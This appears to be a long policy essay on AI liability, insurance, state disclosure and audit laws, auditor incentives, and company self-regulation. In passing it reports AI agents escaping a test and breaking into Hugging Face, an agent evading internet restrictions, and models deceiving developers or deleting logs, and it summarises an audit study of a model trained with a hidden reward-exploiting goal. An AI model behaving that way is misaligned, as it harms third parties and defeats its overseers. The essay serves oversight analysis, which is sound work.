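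Suppose an AI firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve the chance, reducing expected harm by $250 million a year, 2.5 times its cost.

The firm, however, has only $5 billion. If the disaster happens, it loses everything and the victims go without the other $45 billion. Its own expected loss is therefore 1 per cent of $5 billion, or $50 million a year. The precaution would reduce that to $25 million but costs $100 million, so the firm declines. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Larger verdicts don't help, because the firm can't lose more than the $5 billion it has.

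The result depends on what the firm can pay and on the liability rule:

| What the firm can pay | Yearly saving from the precaution under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $50 billion or more | $250 million | $500 million |

A firm with $50 billion would buy the precaution under either strict liability or negligence, but a firm with $15 billion would buy it only under negligence. The difference arises because a careful firm still has to pay for accidents under strict liability, whereas under negligence it owes nothing if it has taken reasonable care. This complicates Ohm's case, though the negligence figures depend on a court being able to tell whether the firm took the precaution and judging it careless if it didn't. If victims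 can't prove the firm was careless, negligence loses this advantage.

The largest AI developers are much richer than the invented firm, so the calculation is less worrying in their case than for a start-up. But victims cannot collect a company's market value, which may collapse after a disaster that ruins the company's future sales. A rich company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, since a parent is usually not liable for a subsidiary's debts.

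A firm's ability to pay also makes no difference if nobody traces the harm to it. If victims could identify the responsible firm in only one case out of four, the precaution would save even the firm with $50 billion just $62.5 million a year under strict liability, so the firm would decline it.

### Insurance and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay before the disaster. An insurer covering the full $50 billion would have to charge about $500 million a year, or $250 million if the firm took the precaution. The firm would then save $250 million in premiums by spending $100 million on the precaution. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report published by the Institute for Law & AI, recommends mandatory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some AI harms.

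The discount works only if the insurer can tell whether the precaution is in place and how much it helps. Judging this takes the kind of technical knowledge that liability was supposed to spare the government from needing. Car insurers learn from millions of accidents a year, but nobody has such a record for escaped AI agents, and the agents change before one can accumulate. Keith also reports from the Caucus panel that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. An insurer that could absorb one customer's losses might not survive a fault that hit most of its customers in the same week.

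The panel discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents. Each American nuclear plant buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that policy covers, the owners of all the reactors help pay the rest. The policy and these contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. A shared fund gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But the Act also caps the industry's liability, and if the cap in the invented case were below $20 billion, the insurance discount would be too small to justify the $100 million precaution.

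Courts could also use punitive damages to charge a firm for a disaster it could not afford. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed adding them when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running a much larger risk. Suppose the invented firm has a 20 per cent chance each year of a near miss with the same cause as the disaster. The expected harm it would never pay for is 1 per cent of $45 billion, or $450 million a year. Charging $2.25 billion for each near miss would cover this, because 20 per cent of $2.25 billion is also $450 million. The firm can afford that bill, and the precaution now saves it about $250 million a year by halving both risks.

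A judge would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that did not happen, and the parties' experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation will be constitutional. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, the charge here would be 225 times that amount. Somebody also has to sue, and Hugging Face's decision shows that the victim of a near miss may prefer not to. OpenAI published an account of the July breach, but a company that expected to pay billions for such an admission might try harder to keep the next breach quiet.

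Murphy's threat of prison avoids some of these problems, because an executive can't escape a sentence by letting the company go bankrupt. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is pursuing a civil version. His complaint against OpenAI seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", according to his office. Altman could not pay for a $50 billion disaster either, but the threat to his own money might affect his decisions more than a threat to the company's.

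### Useful products and shared blame

RedState argues that heavy liability would chill American AI development while the country competes with China, and compares Hawley's plan to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison is reasonable when a criminal directs an agent to steal, but it fits the Hugging Face breach poorly because no criminal was directing the AI.

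Vaccines provide better support for the worry that liability discourages useful products. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over alleged injuries from the whooping-cough vaccine helped drive most of its manufacturers out of the American market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. Under full liability, a vaccine maker pays for injuries but doesn't receive most of the benefit of preventing an epidemic, which can make it too cautious. A developer whose model helps thousands of companies repair security flaws is in a similar position. Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they pass an outside certification. This could reduce excess caution, but if the certificate is easy to get, developers might just take less care.

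Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because they cannot control what strangers do to a published model. Keith reports that liability is hard to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model. If the original developer had to pay for everything, companies with assets to lose could stop publishing open models, leaving only developers who are abroad or have too little money to be worth suing. Making only the last modifier pay may leave the victim with a claim against an anonymous account. Negligence seems more sensible than strict liability here, because a court could ask whether, before publishing the weights, the developer tested how easily people could remove the safeguards.

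Harm from a hosted agent can have several contributors too. One company trains the model, another sells the agent, and a business gives it passwords, perhaps through an employee who never told the IT department. Suppose three firms expected to share the $50 billion equally under strict liability, and only the developer could take the $100 million precaution. The developer would decline, because the precaution would save it only about $83 million a year. Courts can avoid this by letting the victim collect full damages from any one defendant, but contracts may shift the cost afterwards. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, even though those customers can't redesign the model. The terms don't bind a stranger whose computers the agent attacks, so the stranger could still sue the provider.

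Damages can't bring back someone who has died, but the threat of having to pay them may prevent deaths by making a company more careful. That threat is unlikely to work for a harm so large that no company could pay a meaningful fraction of the damages, or one that would leave no one to sue. Courts can sometimes issue an order in advance when harm is likely and money would not repair it. Florida has asked for an order stopping OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". The judge would need to understand the technology, or trust an outside examiner who does, to decide which guardrails are good enough.

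## Disclosure and independent audit

Judges deciding whether a developer's guardrails are good enough, insurers setting premiums, and agencies that can block a release all need information that is mostly held by the developer. Disclosure and audit laws are meant to make this information available outside the company while leaving the developer free to build and sell what it likes.

These laws impose three duties, often all called "transparency". A developer may have to publish its safety policies, which helps only if it knows the relevant facts about its own AI models. It may have to report incidents, which helps only if someone who reads the report can act on it. Or it may have to let outsiders examine its models and records. Examination relies least on the developer's word, but auditors need enough access to see the relevant evidence, enough skill to understand it and enough independence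 to report what they find.

### What three states require

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois passed SB 315 that summer. The laws share much of their text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require as identical, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a framework in the same words.

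The heaviest duties in all three states apply to developers of frontier AI models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois is the only one that requires an audit:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (final version) | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
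| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

$3 million is about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that meets the revenue test. In all three states, the attorney general enforces the law.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and manage the risks of internal use. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They may not make materially misleading statements about any of this, though the law allows reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

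The developer writes the framework, and the state holds it to what it wrote. A developer that promises to test every model for sabotage breaks the law if it skips a test, but it could hardly break a promise to consider suitable testing. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. The developer can also weaken a promise later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

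SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the 24-hour rule and shortens the other deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours can also start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't easily gain time by leaving the investigation unfinished.

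Both laws define an incident narrowly. Most categories require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The breach of Hugging Face caused none of these harms. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it did not have to report the breach to California.

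In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review them and may pass them to other authorities. From 2027 it will also publish an anonymised annual summary. SB 53 gives the office no power to stop a model. In New York, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which is better equipped because it can write rules and recover its costs from the large developers. These developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years to operate in the state, but the contents the Act lists for it are company names, addresses, major owners and contact people, with no information about the model.

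Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a more useful register in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), one that would let officials act on what developers disclose. Developers would confidentially tell a national registry how large each frontier model is, what data went into it, which tests they ran and what they know about its dangers. Business customers would have to check that a model is registered before buying access, much as employers check that a new employee may work in the country. If one developer disclosed a danger that others had missed, officials could suspend the affected registrations, and customers would have to stop using those models. The customer checks would not cover a model that a developer runs only inside its own company.

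A register can't supply facts the developer doesn't have. The RubyGems attack, which outside researchers linked to OpenAI's agents, suggests that developers sometimes don't have them. In other cases, employees know something the company would rather not report. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who handle critical safety risks and report a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell the person who made the report each month what the company has done about it. These protections may prove more useful than the published frameworks, because an employee has less reason than a company to describe a problem vaguely.

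### The first audit mandate

DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit duty as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a vendor's summary, adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

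California nearly required audits before Illinois did. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, and later dropped it. The Illinois requirement takes effect two years earlier than that. If auditors aren't ready by then, companies will still produce audit reports because the law requires them, and readers will struggle to tell that the work was poor.

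Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the new duty a "compliance audit". Such an audit can catch a company breaking its promises, but it helps less when the promises are weak, because the company can pass by keeping them.

### Two designs for private oversight

Hadfield thinks governments can't write detailed technical rules for AI because the necessary science doesn't exist yet and companies hold most of the existing knowledge. Leaving the details to the industry lets companies decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Her alternative, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a "regulatory market".

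The government would set outcomes and license several private regulators to achieve them. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be fewer accidents than human drivers have. For a language model, it might be that the model gives a terrorist no more help in building a biological weapon than existing tools do. Each private regulator would devise its own tests and requirements, and every AI developer would have to sign up with one. Developers could switch regulators, so the regulators would have a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcome.

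Dean Ball, who also argues for entity-based regulation, prefers a voluntary scheme. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards, certify developers that meet them and audit each one yearly. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, but would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners aren't liable when a customer uses it for fraud.

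The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models. Ball says that OpenAI could and likely should face liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, so the protection would not apply to the Hugging Face breach. The judgment-proof problem also weakens his plan. A small developer that could never pay for a disaster gains little from protection against lawsuits, so it would have the least reason to accept an auditor, even though some of these developers are among the companies that most need one.

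California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, applied a similar idea. In its first version, the attorney general would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and a developer certified by one could use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This defence is broader than Ball's because it isn't limited to misuse by others. AB 1405, from the same year, would require auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. A register like this makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors but does little to improve auditors' skills.

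### Whether competing auditors grow lenient

A private regulator has an incentive to be lenient if companies can leave it for another. New York State's vehicle emissions tests, which private garages compete to carry out, show how strong this incentive can be. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed about 28 million tests and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. It also found that drivers were less likely to return to a garage that had failed their car.

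Hadfield answers that leniency has a limit, because a regulator that loses its licence loses all its customers at once. Whether this is enough depends on how likely the government is to notice. Suppose a private regulator makes $10 million a year from each of three developers, and could attract two more by going easy on them. Its profit would rise from $30 million to $50 million a year until the government found out and closed it down. If future profits are discounted at 10 per cent a year, and the first year's are counted in full, staying strict is worth $330 million. Leniency is worth less if the government has more than about a 7 per cent chance of catching it each year, which looks achievable.

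But if the government learns of leniency only after a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year, leniency is worth $500 million and the threat fails. Hadfield argues that officials can judge outcomes without knowing the best way to achieve them. That is convincing for car accidents, which happen daily and are easy to count, but nobody can count the biological attacks that a model made slightly more likely. For rare harms, the government would have to check the auditors' work directly.

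Ball tries to give developers a reason to avoid lax auditors. If a private body ignores violations and the government revokes its licence, every developer it certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. He admits that this is a blunt instrument, and officials may hesitate to use it. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large audit firms remained. In 2005 American prosecutors had a strong case against one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, but settled for $456 million instead of putting it on trial. Many observers believed this was partly because prosecutors feared being left with three. If half the AI industry used the same certifier, deciding to close it would be at least as difficult.

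#### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

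They randomly chose about half the plants to keep the old system. For the others they changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference appeared even among auditors who worked under both systems, so more honest people taking the new jobs can't fully explain it. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of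 the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got them all at once. Still, an auditor in Illinois will have much the same relationship with its client as auditors in Gujarat had before the changes. A rule against financial interests stops the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the developer still hires the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Illinois could instead assign auditors itself and pay them from a fund financed by a fee on developers. New York already charges large developers a share of its office's costs.

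Other parts of the Gujarat reform are harder to copy. Its auditors measured known pollutants with standard instruments and compared the results with legal limits. A second engineer could repeat the measurement and show that the first had lied. AI auditors have no agreed way to measure a model's tendency to deceive, so two honest teams may reach different answers. The model may also change between audits, though the developer could keep a frozen copy for the second team. There are only a few frontier developers, so random assignment would draw on a small pool of auditors who may hope to work for those companies one day. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut down a serious offender, whereas Illinois can fine a serious offender $1 million.

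I would expect the result about incentives to carry over better than the result about pollution.

### What auditors can learn with different access

An auditor who can only send queries to a model can establish that a behaviour exists, for example by observing an agent delete its own logs during a test. Establishing that the agent never does this is much harder, because a limited number of test runs can miss rare behaviour. Queries also don't distinguish a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin from one that doesn't know how.

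Hadfield gives the example of testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. An auditor can write worrying prompts and read the answers, but can't see how often real users send such prompts, or whether the good answers come from the model's training or from a separate filter. The auditor may not know which of the company's models answered, or whether the company will change it next week.

Internal records fill some of these gaps. Logs show what agents did in real use, and training records show when the model changed. Minutes and emails can reveal whether staff warned about a danger before a release. A compliance audit needs this evidence because it shows what the company did rather than what the model can do. But records contain only what somebody chose to keep, and auditors usually get them through the company. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, depended on OpenAI for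 the material when it investigated the Hugging Face breach.

With full access, an auditor can run the model without its filters, examine its internal activity and train it further. Further training can settle the question about the toxin. If a small amount makes the model give expert instructions, the knowledge was probably already there, and anyone who stole the weights could get at it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. One failure is thin evidence, and the teams knew there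 was something to find, which a real auditor would not. Still, the result suggests that if lawmakers call for independent testing without specifying what access auditors get, the audits may miss hidden problems.

Even full access doesn't make a model transparent, because, as Hadfield notes, nobody can yet interpret the billions of operations inside one. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models grow more powerful. An auditor with access to the weights may therefore learn less in 2028 than in 2025.

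#### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The voluntary White House accord that month also included outside auditors.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, whereas an auditor may come once a year. This suits AI development because a company can build a dangerous model and start using it internally between annual visits. It also gives outsiders a chance to examine plans for a risky test before it begins. Of the arrangements in this section, it comes closest to what was needed in July.

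Working on-site doesn't guarantee that examiners will see a problem, though. Over 100 government bank examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its traders lost more than $6 billion, but none of them sat in the unit that made the trades. If an AI company shows an evaluator only its finished models, the evaluator could similarly miss an experimental one. Examiners who work with the same people for years may also come to share their view of what is normal. Rotating evaluators helps, but each new one needs months to learn how the company works.

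The pledges are voluntary, so the companies can choose the evaluators, decide what the evaluators see and end the arrangement. Under SB 53, if a developer wrote its pledge into its published framework, California could fine the developer for breaking it. The developer could still remove the pledge, but would have to do so publicly and give its reasons.

### Secrets, security and paperwork

Developers object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. A rival would learn a lot from the details of a training run, and a company that expects to lose its discoveries has less reason to make them. The laws allow redactions, but in California the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Hadfield's registry avoids the problem because developers give the information only to officials, as companies already do with their tax returns.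 Protecting trade secrets is therefore a poor reason to withhold information from an auditor who is bound to secrecy, though it is a good reason not to publish everything.

The security objection is more serious. Someone who steals an unreleased model's weights can run it without safeguards, and every auditor with a copy is another target for thieves. The developer can reduce this risk by having auditors examine the weights on its own computers, without letting them take the weights away. Incident reports create a similar risk, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone else repeat it. California and New York both exempt these reports from their public-records laws, so outside researchers can't learn from them and will have to rely on the anonymised annual summaries. Those summaries won't contain much if only a handful of companies have anything to report and officials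 have to hide which company did what.

Critics of disclosure also doubt that it changes anything. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, found only partial or vague alignment, and called the law "foundational but limited". However, the analysis assesses the law's wording, and even a well-drafted law can fail.

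New York City has required independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Not all the others were breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision and leaves employers to judge whether theirs do. Outsiders could not tell an exempt employer from one that had ignored the law. The frontier AI laws are better in this respect because their coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which are harder to argue about than how much a tool assisted someone.

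Qualified people produced Gujarat's old audits every year, but the audits were mostly useless. They became useful when the auditors no longer needed to please the plants they audited and someone checked their readings. Illinois has until January 2028 to arrange something similar for AI, and it would probably have to amend its law to stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

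## Self-regulation and supervision of companies

Between yearly audits, staff at an AI developer decide who may use an unreleased model and whether a risky test is isolated well enough to begin. Some approaches therefore try to govern the company as a whole. Under self-regulation, the company writes its own safety rules and answers to its customers, staff and investors. Under supervision, a government agency examines the company continuously and can demand changes before anyone is harmed.

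### The argument for trusting developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, and they can change a safeguard in a day, while a legislature may need a year. They also have a reputation to lose, since a hospital is unlikely to give its passwords to an AI agent known for breaking into other people's computers.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that recruitment can encourage responsible practices at other companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it counteracts the commercial pressure to cut corners. He gives no figures and is praising his own company, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes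 hard for researchers.

Reputation only punishes harm that people notice and trace to the company, though. Customers may never hear about a close call inside a laboratory.

Other industries have tried self-regulation with mixed results. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association made its members adopt a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. For years, the association had no real penalties for ignoring the code. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Self-regulation is usually thought to have worked better in the American nuclear industry, where plant operators founded an inspection institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute's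 ratings affect plants' insurance premiums, and a government regulator can shut a plant that ignores the institute's advice.

### What AI companies promised and what they did

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and the protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study led by Jennifer Wang, used public evidence to score how well they kept those commitments. The average company got about half the available points, and the average for protecting weights was 17 per cent. A company can protect its weights without publicly describing how, so some companies may protect them better than their scores indicate.

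Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability with safeguards for each, and committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

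On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund describe another flaw in the old policy. Admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it.

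Anthropic's main argument holds only if its presence at the frontier does more to improve safety than to speed up everyone else, and a company is poorly placed to judge that about itself. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote in the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund say that many people still took the pause commitment as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard every AI company's safety commitments as worthless.

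Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but moved its goal of protecting model weights from state-level thieves to a list of industry-wide recommendations. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones, and a list of safety goals that are expressly "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than making a promise nobody would keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. For example, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had met, almost three months early, a goal for testing its safeguards. It had set the goal, built the testing system and run the comparison itself.

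On 30 November, nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, and Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This fits the reputation argument, but one share price movement is weak evidence and six weeks is a short delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as applying to general release, so training and internal use could continue.

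OpenAI has held back too. It stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused work on its most capable models again after an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

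The shelved release is good evidence for self-regulation, because the company found the problem first and gave up a product. The training pauses are weaker evidence. One followed a break-in at another company, and OpenAI had to stop again within weeks of restarting. OpenAI also decides when it is safe to resume.

### Two companies and one release date

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model ready and compete for a market worth $20 billion. If both release now, or both wait for better safeguards, each gets $10 billion. If only one releases now, it gets $16 billion and the other gets $4 billion.

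Each release without the safeguards has a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident. An accident would make the public distrust AI in general, so it would cost both companies $20 billion each, whichever of them caused it. Every early release therefore lowers each company's expected profit by $4 billion. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
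| A releases now | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A makes $2 billion more by releasing now. B faces the same choice, so both release and make $2 billion each, although they would have made $10 billion each if both had waited. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or ignorant. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

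A strong enough reputational penalty would change the result. If customers and recruits turned away from a company that released early, and this cost it more than $2 billion in business, waiting would be more profitable whatever the rival did. But if the market were twice as large and accidents cost the same, the penalty would have to exceed $8 billion. These figures also leave out harm to anyone else, so even a company without rivals might release too soon.

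Each company could instead promise to wait for as long as the other does. Each would then have an easy choice between $10 billion and $2 billion. Anthropic has made some commitments of this kind, which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It would need a way to check, because although a rival's public release is obvious, a rival that keeps training or uses its new model internally may appear from outside to be waiting.

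### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set some dates, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports:

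| What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep them out of technical systems they should not enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
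| An independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord helps with the competition problem in one respect. Rivals accepted the same duties on the same day, so no signatory has to pay for an auditor while the others don't. But the accord does little about the choice in the example, since none of the four promises requires a company to delay a model.

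The accord is not a law, and it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat. A signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving the public, but a company that promised only to "aim" for something does not break its promise if it falls short.

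The Associated Press reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". But the accord says that laws or regulations could eventually include the same measures, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. By early December the companies had mostly agreed on when to start, so it is too early to judge whether the controls work.

### Why the company might be a better trigger

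Regulators must first decide which companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who object to regulating uses of AI, argue for entity-based regulation, in which legal duties depend on who the developer is.

The case for supervising companies rests on the assumption that no property of a model reliably marks it as dangerous. California's SB-1047 would have covered models above a certain amount of training compute. Shortly after the governor vetoed it in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which performed better by using more computing power on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

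Counting the compute is also becoming harder. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work. A covered model might help design a more efficient successor that uses too little compute to be covered. Instead of using compute as a proxy, lawmakers could regulate any model that shows a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving its developer, but then a developer could avoid the law by not looking for that tendency.

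Ball and Ramakrishnan also assume that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves. Rules about individual models would miss this kind of risk. For example, a developer might fail to protect a secret training method that a foreign government then steals, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might quietly abolish an internal committee that was supposed to stop dangerous projects. A model that is harmless alone may also become dangerous when the company combines it with another.

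Finally, they assume that lawmakers can identify the right companies. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Spending is easier for a generalist legislator to follow than training methods, and the list of companies changes more slowly than the list of models. A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but bank and labour regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few companies the split would be obvious.

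The proposal specifies whom the law should cover but not how strict it should be. A mild law would require developers to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model they are training, storing or using, and on the tests and precautions they have applied. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. Under the strictest law, inspectors would monitor developers as closely as they monitor nuclear plants.

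Even the mild version covers internal use, because the duties begin when a company crosses the spending threshold, whether or not it releases anything. An examiner could ask how staff isolate a hacking test, who can give an unreleased agent access to the internet, and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. California's SB 53 already has a revenue test and rules on internal use, but it doesn't provide for on-site inspections.

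### How supervisors handled Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators have supervised American banks for more than a century. Examiners rate a bank's management, its ability to pay depositors who want their money back, and other aspects of its health. They also issue formal findings, which the bank must address. These powers give them more influence than most inspectors have, but Silicon Valley Bank still collapsed under their supervision.

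Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates rose sharply in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank.

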